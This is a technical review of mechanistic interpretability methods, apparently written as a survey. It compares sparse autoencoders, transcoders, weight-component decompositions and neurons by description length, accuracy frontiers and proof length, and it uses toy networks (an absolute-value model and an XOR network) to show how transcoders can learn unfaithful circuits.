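A lookup table shows why the length must include the dictionary. If a dictionary has one entry for each activation in a dataset of 500 million tokens, identifying an entry takes only 29 bits per token. This is shorter than both A and B if the dictionary isn't counted. But storing each entry takes $768 \times 8 = 6{,}144$ bits, so counting the dictionary makes the lookup table about ten times as long as A.

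Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a real SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes. The SAE has 65 active entries out of 25,000 and needs at most 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. They report 13,993 bits for a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but this seems to be a mistake, because they multiply the bits for the value by the bits for naming the entry instead of adding them as their own formula does. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, so the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin.

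They also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those that reached the same error on test images. The SAE with the shortest code had features that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with more active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with fewer learned something close to whole digits. Measuring error on test images also penalizes lookup tables, which have no entries for new images. The result is encouraging, but it is based on how a sample of features looked, and digits have a much simpler structure than language.

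### Activations, weights or the computation?

Braun and colleagues derived a similar cost for weight components. With $C$ components, the idealized cost of an input is

$$\sum_{\text{active } c} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\big),$$

where $r_c$ is the number of rank-one matrices needed to build component $c$, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits charged for each. Suppose $C$ is 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 8. Two rank-one pieces that always work together cost 42.6 bits as separate components but 29.3 bits as one, because we need to name only one component.

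If the pieces sometimes work separately, merging them means the explanation sometimes includes a piece that the network isn't using. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same kind of length measure to group their components, and they derive when merging shortens the explanation. For two equally common pieces and the numbers above, it does so if the second piece matters in more than 55% of the cases where the first does. The threshold is 13% with $\alpha = 1$ and 83% with $\alpha = 32$. At $\alpha = 0$, everything merges back into the original network. So $\alpha$ largely determines how many parts the network appears to have, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully.

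Researchers want a short description of a network's computation, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give short descriptions of activations, and parameter decomposition gives short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. Both are only proxies for a description of the computation.

A short description of a network's behavior or activations can be wrong about its mechanism. Suppose a network stores all 10,000 answers about cities. The two-step explanation reproduces its behavior with 1,500 entries, so choosing the shortest code for behavior alone would favor a false account of the mechanism. Choosing the shortest code for activations likewise favors merging two features that always occur together, even if later layers use them separately.

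Measuring weights comes closer to measuring the computation, but a simple matrix can still take part in a complicated computation. A measure of length that counts only active components and their ranks gives no reason to split a component that serves two unrelated circuits, so Bushnaq and colleagues penalize frequently used components. They justify the penalty partly on the grounds that rounding errors in a component do damage each time the network uses it, so a frequently used component needs more accurate numbers. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a component used four times as often needs about one more bit per number. But they say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error, and that finding a general measure of a component's computational simplicity is an open problem.

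Their circuits don't provide a measure of length either. The graphs show how strongly one component influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. A full description would also have to cover how several components combine their effects on the same neuron.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to rule out descriptions that are short because they are vague, such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any part of a network and almost uninformative. They require an explanation to contain enough detail to rebuild what each explained part does, to within a set error, and then look for the simplest explanation that does so. They acknowledge that simplicity depends on the interpreter's goals and background, so they replace it with a bound based on the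 structure of the model. This makes the measure easier to compute, but it doesn't guarantee that people will find the shortest version the easiest to understand.

Another option is to measure the length of a proof. Ayonrinde and colleagues point to 2024 work by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who wrote formal proofs that a model performs well on a task. A better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs. A proof has to deal with how the model gets its answers, so its length is closer to a measure of the computation, but it also depends on which steps the proof system allows.

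### How the code brings the units back in

Choosing the shortest description of the activations would not select an explanation in terms of features. Anyone with a network's weights and the text can compute the activations exactly. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, which take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, and each token of the text takes fewer than 16 bits. Beyond about three million tokens, the weights and text together take fewer bits than dictionary A's description, but they don't explain the activations.

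Researchers therefore restrict the kinds of description they allow. Ayonrinde and colleagues require each feature to be understandable on its own, so that the explanation of several features is the sum of their separate explanations. This requirement is sensible for human readers, but it also assumes that the network computes with units that make sense one at a time, which may not be true.

Even among sparse dictionaries, which units look best can depend on the code. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, and both occur on 8%. One dictionary has an entry for each concept. Another has separate entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". If the code treats every entry as independent, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do in a similar example, the first dictionary needs 0.94 bits per token and the second needs 0.69. If A and B instead occur independently, still on 10% of tokens each,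 the first needs slightly fewer bits, 0.94 against 0.95. Ayonrinde and colleagues present this comparison as a way to decide when a dictionary should split features. It is less extreme than a sparsity penalty, which always favors the second dictionary.

But both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases: neither concept, A only, B only, or both. Encoding the case directly takes 0.68 bits in the first example with either dictionary. So the second dictionary's apparent advantage came from encoding entries without using the relations between them.

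The choice of code also matters when features have several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups dictionary entries into blocks that become active together, so a feature can be a small subspace instead of a single direction. If dictionary A's 32 active entries came in eight blocks of four, naming them would take 81 bits instead of 330. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, block codes were shorter than an ordinary SAE's at every dictionary width and level of sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. This is evidence of real structure in the activations, because a block code has to encode every value in an active block and so saves little unless the entries in a block tend to be active together. It doesn't show that later layers use the blocks as units.

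Neurons and dictionary features differ even more in how many bits they take to specify. Each MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, so if the receiver has the weights, we can name a neuron in 12 bits. Describing a new direction takes 6,144 bits, but naming one from dictionary A takes only 14 if the receiver already has that dictionary. Our choice of what the receiver starts with can therefore settle the dispute over units before anyone looks at the network.

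### A constant can still be large

A theorem about general-purpose programming languages seems to offer a way out. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any two such languages there is a constant $c$ such that, for every sequence $s$,

$$|K_1(s) - K_2(s)| \le c.$$

A program written in one language will run in another if it is combined with an interpreter for the first. This adds roughly the length of the interpreter, a constant that hardly matters for long enough sequences.

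However, the constant can be arbitrarily large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language that works like an ordinary one except that a very short program prints a chosen long sequence. Someone could likewise build a code in which a single bit stands for their preferred decomposition of GPT-2.

Andrey Kolmogorov recognized the problem in 1965. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes him supposing that reasonable languages would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". That would make little difference to the complexity of *War and Peace*, his example, but circuits are much shorter than novels. Naming the six components, out of 9,972, that explain "her" in "The princess lost her crown" takes 70 bits, while naming the 150 components found with an adversary takes 1,118. If each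 explanation's length could change by 600 bits from one language to another, a change of language could reverse which explanation is shorter.

For whole dictionaries, the constant can be very large. Translating dictionary B's features for a receiver who doesn't have them requires sending B's decoder, which is 6.44 billion bits long. B gives the shorter description from the first token if the receiver already has both dictionaries' decoders, but only after 35 million tokens if the receiver has neither.

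The theorem also doesn't apply to the codes that researchers use. It concerns the shortest program in a general-purpose language, and no procedure can find that program for every sequence. Codes for SAEs are much more restricted, so the difference in length between two of them can grow with every token. The block code above saves about 250 bits each time, and the total saving has no fixed limit.

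Grünwald replies to the charge of arbitrariness with a newer version of the principle, which measures how many distinguishable hypotheses a whole class contains instead of assigning a length to each one. In one experiment, researchers generated small datasets from one formula for perceived brightness, then fitted both that formula and another to the data. Each formula had two adjustable numbers, but the wrong one fitted better 67% of the time because it was more flexible. The newer measure corrects for this difference in flexibility, which counting adjustable numbers would miss.

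This removes much of the arbitrariness for well-behaved statistical models. Large dictionaries probably don't meet the conditions, because many different settings can give nearly the same reconstructions. Researchers must also decide whether the data are activations, weights or computations, and which classes of explanation to compare. A simple safeguard would be to calculate each length under several codes, including one designed for the competing explanation's units. If an explanation in terms of dictionary features is shorter even under a code designed for neurons, its advantage can't be due to the choice of code.

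## How can rival decompositions be compared on accuracy and length?

Anyone can shorten an explanation by leaving things out, so its length means little unless we also know its error. Researchers therefore plot explanations by length and error. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of explanations that no other explanation dominates.

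Most methods give a curve instead of a single point, because one can vary how many units the explanation may use. Suppose methods A and B replace the same part of a network and raise its loss by these amounts:

| Bits per token | Increase in loss with A | Increase in loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The frontier consists of A at 100 and 200 bits and B at 400 and 800. If an increase of 0.40 nats is acceptable, A at 200 bits is the better choice, because B needs 400 bits to do as well. A limit of 0.20 nats requires B, since A never gets that low. Researchers who tested both methods only at 200 bits, or only at 400, would find one clearly better and miss that the order reverses at the other length.

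We should expect such crossings when we compare a learned dictionary with a network's own parts. With every neuron switched on, the neurons reproduce their MLP exactly, and the weight components from the earlier sections nearly do. A transcoder has some error however many of its features are active. So if a transcoder is more accurate than neurons for short explanations, their curves must cross.

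### Weight components against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues simultaneously replaced all four MLPs in their small language model with weight components, per-layer transcoders or cross-layer transcoders, and measured the increase in loss. They measured length by counting active parts in three ways, since the parts differ in kind.

The sizes of the parts show how much the choice can matter. The residual stream in this model has 768 numbers per token, and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. A weight component in an MLP has one direction in each of these spaces, so it contains 3,840 numbers. A per-layer transcoder feature reads along one direction in the residual stream and writes along another, which makes 1,536 numbers. A cross-layer feature has one direction for reading and a separate one for each MLP output it contributes to. Here is what ten active parts per weight matrix, or per transcoder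 layer, come to under each count:

| | Per matrix or transcoder layer | Per MLP output | Numbers in the active parts, per MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight components | 10 | 20 | 76,800 |
| Per-layer transcoder | 10 | 10 | 15,360 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 10 | 25 on average | 26,880 on average |

The first count doesn't account for an MLP having two weight matrices and so needing two sets of components. It also counts a cross-layer feature once even if it changes four MLP outputs. The second count corrects for both, but it may overstate the length of explanations from cross-layer transcoders, because a reader who understands a feature at one layer doesn't have to learn it again at the next. The third count includes the size of each part, but someone who looks up a component's label doesn't read its 3,840 numbers, so this size may have little to do with how hard the explanation is to follow.

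All three counts also favor weight components by omitting the step between an MLP's two matrices. Components in the first matrix affect those in the second only through the 3,072 neurons between them, and a full explanation would have to describe that step. A transcoder feature replaces it with a simple threshold.

When Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method in its usual way, weight components dominated both kinds of transcoder under all three counts, even the third, which favors them least. However, the test measured final predictions, which weight components are trained to preserve, while transcoders are trained to reproduce each MLP's output.

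The researchers then trained transcoders on final predictions too, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer, and the weight components no longer dominated them. When each transcoder received the input that the original MLP would have had, per-layer transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for weight components.

These transcoders did much worse on a kind of input they hadn't trained on, so which method ranks higher depends on how one combines the tests. Transcoders rank higher if each method is judged by its best test. Using the worst test instead favors weight components, even over the most robust transcoders, because the components' increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 nats throughout.

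Bushnaq and colleagues regard the higher loss in matched tests as an expected consequence of faithfulness. Defenders of any losing method could say the same, but the steady results across tests give this argument some independent support. The steadiness is also a concern, because replacing one MLP should do much less damage than replacing four. It did with transcoders, but with weight components the loss rose by at least 0.32 nats in both cases.

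### Neurons as a baseline

Ameisen and colleagues included neurons in an earlier comparison by setting every neuron below some threshold to zero and varying the threshold. Cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones on all their measures, and both did much better than neurons. The largest cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

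Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same weakness in neurons on Gemma 3 4B until they added the trained linear correction described earlier. The correction brought the neurons' KL divergence below that of transcoders, but not their reconstruction error. Counting only active neurons or features leaves out both the correction, which contains about 6.6 million numbers per layer, and the transcoder's dictionary. The open transcoders for this model have 262,144 features per layer, or about 1.3 billion numbers. Counting both the correction and the dictionary would favor the neurons, provided the reader already has the original network.

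They also compared circuits by replacement score, the share of influence on an output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to the explanation's errors. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope project scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active did not. So neurons can do better on one measure of error, worse on another, and have mixed results on a third.

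Arora and colleagues plotted the faithfulness of circuits against their size. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The neurons did as well as SAE features, even though the SAE circuits had an advantage because they could include the SAE's error term as a node. Such a node can contain everything the SAE missed at one place in the network, so counting it as a single unit makes the circuit look shorter than it is.

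Cao and colleagues compared methods at a single length. Their own method, published in September 2026, uses an encoder to select a few active features, as in an SAE, and the selected features determine which weight components run. Training penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation from the features and in reproducing the weight matrix's output from the components. This design ties each component to a feature that people can try to interpret.

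They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, with an average of 32 active components per token, and compared how readable and editable each method's components were. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model spotted the odd one out among passages 62% of the time for the new components and 29% for a transcoder adapted to the same matrix. But deleting the new components was only 2.7 times as specific to a chosen feature as deleting random ones, compared with 4.3 times for the transcoder. On Qwen-3-8B, the new components were about as readable as the transcoder's (57% and 60%), and deleting them was more specific (6.7 times random, compared with 2.5).

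Neither method dominates on Gemma, and a test at one length can't show whether the ranking changes at other lengths. Using the same number of new components as transcoder features also doesn't make the lengths equal, because each new component uses one direction to determine when it runs and another to read the activation, while a transcoder feature uses a single direction for both.

### Making the comparison fair

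*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, makes an unusually well-matched comparison of transcoders and SAEs. Its researchers trained three of each at six places in the model, with identical architectures and training setups. Both kinds rebuilt the same MLP outputs, the transcoders from the MLP's input and the SAEs from the output itself, so their errors were directly comparable. In all six places, the transcoders did about as well as the SAEs or slightly better. With only three of each per place, the safer conclusion is that the transcoders were no worse.

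The match was possible because transcoders and SAEs are so similar. When the units differ more, researchers have to match the conditions deliberately. All methods should replace the same part of the network, since errors accumulate with each additional layer replaced. Researchers should also choose one measure of error in advance and train every method on it. A measure based on final predictions suits all the methods, because some don't try to reproduce intermediate activations. The tests should include conditions that no method was trained for, because matched training alone would have hidden the transcoders' failures on unfamiliar input.

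Lengths also need to be in bits under the same code, as the previous section explained, and they need to include the dictionary. Suppose method B's dictionary adds 150 bits per token to every row of the first table, while A's adds nothing. B then needs 550 bits to reach an increase of 0.20 nats. A at 400 bits, which B dominated before we counted the dictionary, is now on the frontier.

Real dictionaries can be large enough to affect a comparison of length. A transcoder with 32,000 features for one MLP in Bushnaq and colleagues' model would contain about 49 million numbers, while the MLP's weight matrices contain 4.7 million. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their measure of length. This is reasonable only for very large datasets, and even then readers have to learn what the entries mean.

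Larger dictionaries may also contain near-duplicate features. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000. Bushnaq and colleagues compared a small weight decomposition with one eight times as large and found that 2.7% of the smaller one's components had more than one close match. They take this as evidence that weight components don't split into near-duplicates, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because components were not very similar across decompositions.

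### Short proofs and guaranteed accuracy

Another frontier compares a proof's length with the strength of its guarantee. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. According to their explanation, the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

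Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is without any explanation of how it works. Shorter proofs use facts about the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. For example, the researchers showed that a network of this kind answers a sequence correctly if it answers correctly on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. These simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer to check. Even shorter proofs group inputs together and assume the worst about the differences within each group.

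| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group inputs and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group inputs and simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

Checking only the simpler sequences makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. The refinement doubles the guarantee at about the same length by not adding worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the calculation is at its worst when some number is 5, and another part is at its worst when that number is 60. No real input can produce both worst cases at once. The refinement moves most of the second part's dependence on that number into the first part,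 so the proof evaluates that dependence together with the first part.

With lengths rounded this way, the third proof dominates the last two. The last proof relies more heavily on the explanation because it replaces the table of attention scores with a much simpler one that depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on how closely the simpler table matches the original. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple form, although even in the clearest case this accounted for only 41% of the variation.

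*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how one could test explanations of any kind by turning each into a program that reads the network's weights and computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. Because the guarantee is about the network's answers, one could compare explanations that use neurons, features or weight components. A false explanation can make the guarantee weak or the proof long, but it can't make the guarantee false.

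The main drawback is that a good explanation can still give a weak guarantee. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This resembles the earlier problem of an adversary that lines up the noise from unused components, and it is likely to get worse in networks with many layers. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case, but that would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive. Because the networks in this study have no MLPs, the results also have little bearing on the dispute over units, which mostly concerns MLPs.

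### A winner can have the wrong units

Leaving out steps that the network takes can make an explanation shorter without making it less accurate. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the circuit contains a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, Copenhagen features in the first layer write directly to the later layers, so the chain disappears.

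The second circuit is shorter and easier to read. In the first, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the second circuit describes the wrong mechanism, even though both circuits could predict "Denmark" equally well.

Gains in accuracy can also mislead. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, these copies made up 37% of the transcoder's features and 83% of feature activations. Comparing neurons with transcoder features therefore partly means comparing neurons with close copies of themselves.

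In Gemma 3 4B, they also compared how the MLP's output and the transcoder's output respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The features that copy neurons scored about 0.3 by themselves, while all the others together scored about 0.05. The other features can make reconstruction more accurate, but this result gives little reason to think that the MLP computes with them.

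A frontier also includes only the explanations that somebody has found, and the right one may be missing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built for testing interpretability methods, in which every MLP output is a sum of a few vectors from a known list of 8,192. A dictionary of those vectors would reconstruct each output exactly from a few active entries. SAEs with 8,192 entries had room for all of them, but the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was only 0.37 to 0.47.

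In Bushnaq and colleagues' experiments, the weight-component method won the standard comparison but was less reproducible than per-layer transcoders. They trained each method twice with different random seeds and matched each unit to the most similar unit from the other run. The average similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way and about 0.5 for the directions in weight components. They doubt that this settles which method is better, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, several sets of units could share the same point on the frontier, and we could not choose between them by accuracy or length.

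## Which checks catch a decomposition known to be wrong?

Nobody knows the right decomposition of a trained language model, so when two checks disagree about an explanation, we can't tell which check is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a small network whose computation they know exactly and training a transcoder to explain it. If the transcoder learns a different mechanism from the network's, they can see which checks detect the mismatch.

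### A feature that memorizes one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. It has two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Each number in an input is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned features almost identical to the network's own neurons.

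Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The network has no special mechanism for $p$, but the transcoder learned one. It acquired a feature of the form

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b),$$

which responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stay off when the input is $p$.

The transcoder memorizes $p$ because of the sparsity penalty. The correct account needs three active features on $p$, but memorizing it needs only one. Since $p$ makes up 5% of the data, memorizing it lowers the average number of active features per input by 0.1. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty and found that their product determined whether the memorizing feature appeared.

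With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the memorizing feature outputs (1, 1, 1) on $p$, as the network does, so the output for $p$ doesn't reveal the error. If we lower the first number in $p$ to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorizing feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because its three outputs can only change together.

### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when one slightly changes each input. For the first three numbers at $p$, the network and the memorizing feature have the Jacobians

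$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{memorizing}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would cost too much, but one can compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction $v$. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

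$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{network}}v-J_{\text{transcoder}}v\rVert^2=\lVert J_{\text{network}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2,$$

where the right-hand side adds up the squared differences between all entries. In the example, both sides equal 6. Training with this extra term removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off.

A transcoder can use features with small activations and steep slopes to correct its Jacobian while still producing most of its output by memorization. For example, the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1-9.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 on $p$ but a slope of 10, so a penalty on the size of activations barely affects it. Olah used a penalty closer to a count of active features, which penalizes such features more.

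Superposition causes a different problem by making real scores hard to interpret. Suppose a network spreads one feature over 10 neurons that also help represent other things. Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to contain one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for the neurons' other uses. A good explanation of the active feature should leave out the weak ones, so it shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. The memorizing feature's Jacobian, for example, has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the network's, higher than the 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured for a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B. The low score on Gemma is worrying, but nobody knows what a faithful transcoder would score there.

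### Two steps rewritten as one

Olah notes that a single-layer transcoder can differ only to a limited extent from the true mechanism, because it has to reproduce that layer's output before the next layer runs. Similarly, two sorting programs that must agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same program. Cross-layer transcoders can differ more from the true mechanism, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers.

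In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where "a XOR b" is true if exactly one of a and b is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Four neurons in the first layer compute

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

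and a single neuron in the second layer computes

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a is true and b is false, then $e=1$. If c is false and d is true, then $h=1$. When $e$ and $h$ are both 1, $i=1$ and the answer is "true". If c and d are equal, $g$, $h$ and $i$ are all 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs, with up to 32 features in each layer, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever using a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected a case where one XOR is false and canceled the corresponding intermediate values. The resulting circuit goes straight from the inputs to the answer, although the real network has to compute the two XORs first.

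They also trained a separate transcoder for each layer. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

The penalty used to train a cross-layer transcoder increases with each active feature, but increases little when a feature writes to more layers. If the penalty only counts active features, writing to more layers doesn't increase it at all. The more common penalty also depends on the size of what a feature writes, measured as the length of one long vector that joins the feature's vectors for all the layers. The penalty for writing vectors of equal size to four layers is therefore only $\sqrt4=2$ times the penalty for writing to one. With four separate features, one in each layer, it would be four times as large.

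The lookup table uses one feature on each of the four inputs that make the expression true, while the network has three active neurons. But over all 16 inputs, the network is sparser on average. It has three active neurons on four inputs, one on eight and none on four, for an average of 1.25. The lookup table uses one feature on four inputs and two or three on the other twelve, for an average of at least 1.75. This is probably because the researchers standardized the activations before training. An inactive neuron contributes zero, but standardization turns that zero into a negative number, which the transcoder has to produce with an active feature. The lookup table therefore scores well under the transcoder's training objective, but it isn't the shortest description by every measure.

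Lange and colleagues suggest separately penalizing the vector that a feature writes to each layer, which would remove the lower penalty for writing to several layers with one feature. They had not tested this. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would at least prevent the longest shortcuts.

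### Indirect evidence from language models

If the same incentive operates in language models, cross-layer transcoders should perform too much of their computation in early layers. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small in otherwise similar ways. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers across layers.

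They then traced what contributed to Gemma 2 2B's top prediction on several dozen prompts. Nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, but the contribution built up steadily through the model when they used per-layer transcoders. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder.

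The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software license. The per-layer transcoders had features for forms of the word "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features became active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Weakening them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and on an invented license it shifted the predictions toward similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorization.

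The steering result is good evidence that Gemma uses something like the verb-list features, but it doesn't show that the whole per-layer circuit is right. The researchers accept that the model might really memorize the license in a shallow way.

Later work fits their explanation only partly. In the cross-layer transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, the number of active features peaks at 14.4 in layer 16 of 36, so early layers don't dominate. But layer 3 has 13.8, even though its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer has only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high number in early layers to the small penalty for writing to later ones. This doesn't show that the features skip steps, since some of them may represent information that persists through the model.

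Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. That conclusion partly assumes neurons are the right units, because a real feature spread over many neurons would also resemble none of them.

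### How each check does on the two errors

Intervening on the XOR network exposes the false account. Removing the second-layer neuron leaves the network unable to produce an answer, yet the transcoder's circuit has no second step. This test alone isn't conclusive, because the two layers could jointly compute a single feature, in which case both would be needed. To rule this out, we can leave the neuron in place and cut its connections from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. The network's output is then always "false". According to the lookup table, the output shouldn't change, because it depends directly on the four inputs.

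An interchange intervention also contradicts the lookup table. When a, b and c are true and d is false, the network has $g=1$ and $i=0$. If we give the second layer the value $e=1$ from a run where a is true and b is false, $i$ becomes 1, but the lookup table implies that $i$ stays at 0.

In the table below, "measured" means the researchers ran the test or examined the trained transcoder. "Inferred" means the result follows from, or seems likely given, what we know about the network and the transcoder.

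| Check | Memorizing feature (absolute values) | One-step lookup table (XOR) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance recovery | Probably misses it, because the output on $p$ can be right (inferred) | Misses it, because all outputs match (measured) |
| Removing unimportant parts in any combination | Not possible, since the features don't add up to the original weights | Not possible, for the same reason |
| Causal intervention | Should catch it, because removing one neuron affects one number, while removing the feature affects three (inferred) | Catches it when the second layer can't read the first (reported by the researchers, and follows from the weights) |
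| Comparing Jacobians | Catches it (measured) | Should catch it in the second layer, which reads $e$ to $h$ and not the inputs (inferred) |
| Prediction on new inputs | Should catch it on inputs close to $p$ (inferred) | No binary inputs are left to test, and the researchers tried no others |
| Description length | Favors the error on $p$, with one active feature instead of three (inferred) | Favors the error under the transcoder's penalty, but not in a count of the network's active neurons (inferred) |

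Performance recovery has the same weakness here as with the decomposition that stores one weight component per input. Interventions do well in both columns, but only because we know the network's parts and can choose the right place to intervene.

### Is faithfulness more than prediction?

Readers of the XOR study disagreed about whether the lookup table's error matters. One asked for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the network give clearly different outputs, and cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs. Another pointed out that a single layer could do the whole task and asked whether a circuit with the wrong number of steps is then a problem.

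Lange replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct prediction. One model might multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. They would give the same answer for every pair of numbers, but a correct explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other.

The XOR network supports this reply better than the multiplication example does. Consider the one-step formula

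$$\begin{aligned} i' ={}& \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)\\ &+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3). \end{aligned}$$

The formula gives the same answer as the two-step network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. In that range, a and b differ by at most 2, as do c and d, so neither XOR can produce a positive answer alone. When both contribute, the network and the formula both give $|a-b|+|c-d|-3$. They differ only outside that range. For example, if a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are 0, the network outputs 1 and the formula outputs 0.

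The trained lookup table may not match the network as well as this formula does, so testing fractional inputs could still show that the table is wrong. But no test on inputs between −1 and 1 can rule out every one-step account, whereas preventing the second layer from receiving the first layer's output would.

The most practical reason to care about a difference that never affects an answer is that people want to edit networks as well as run them. Someone who believes the one-step account would wrongly expect to be able to delete $e$ to $h$ without changing the final answer. The two positions nearly agree if "prediction" includes predicting the effects of edits. They still differ for someone who will only ever run the network on familiar inputs, and the lookup table is good enough for that person.

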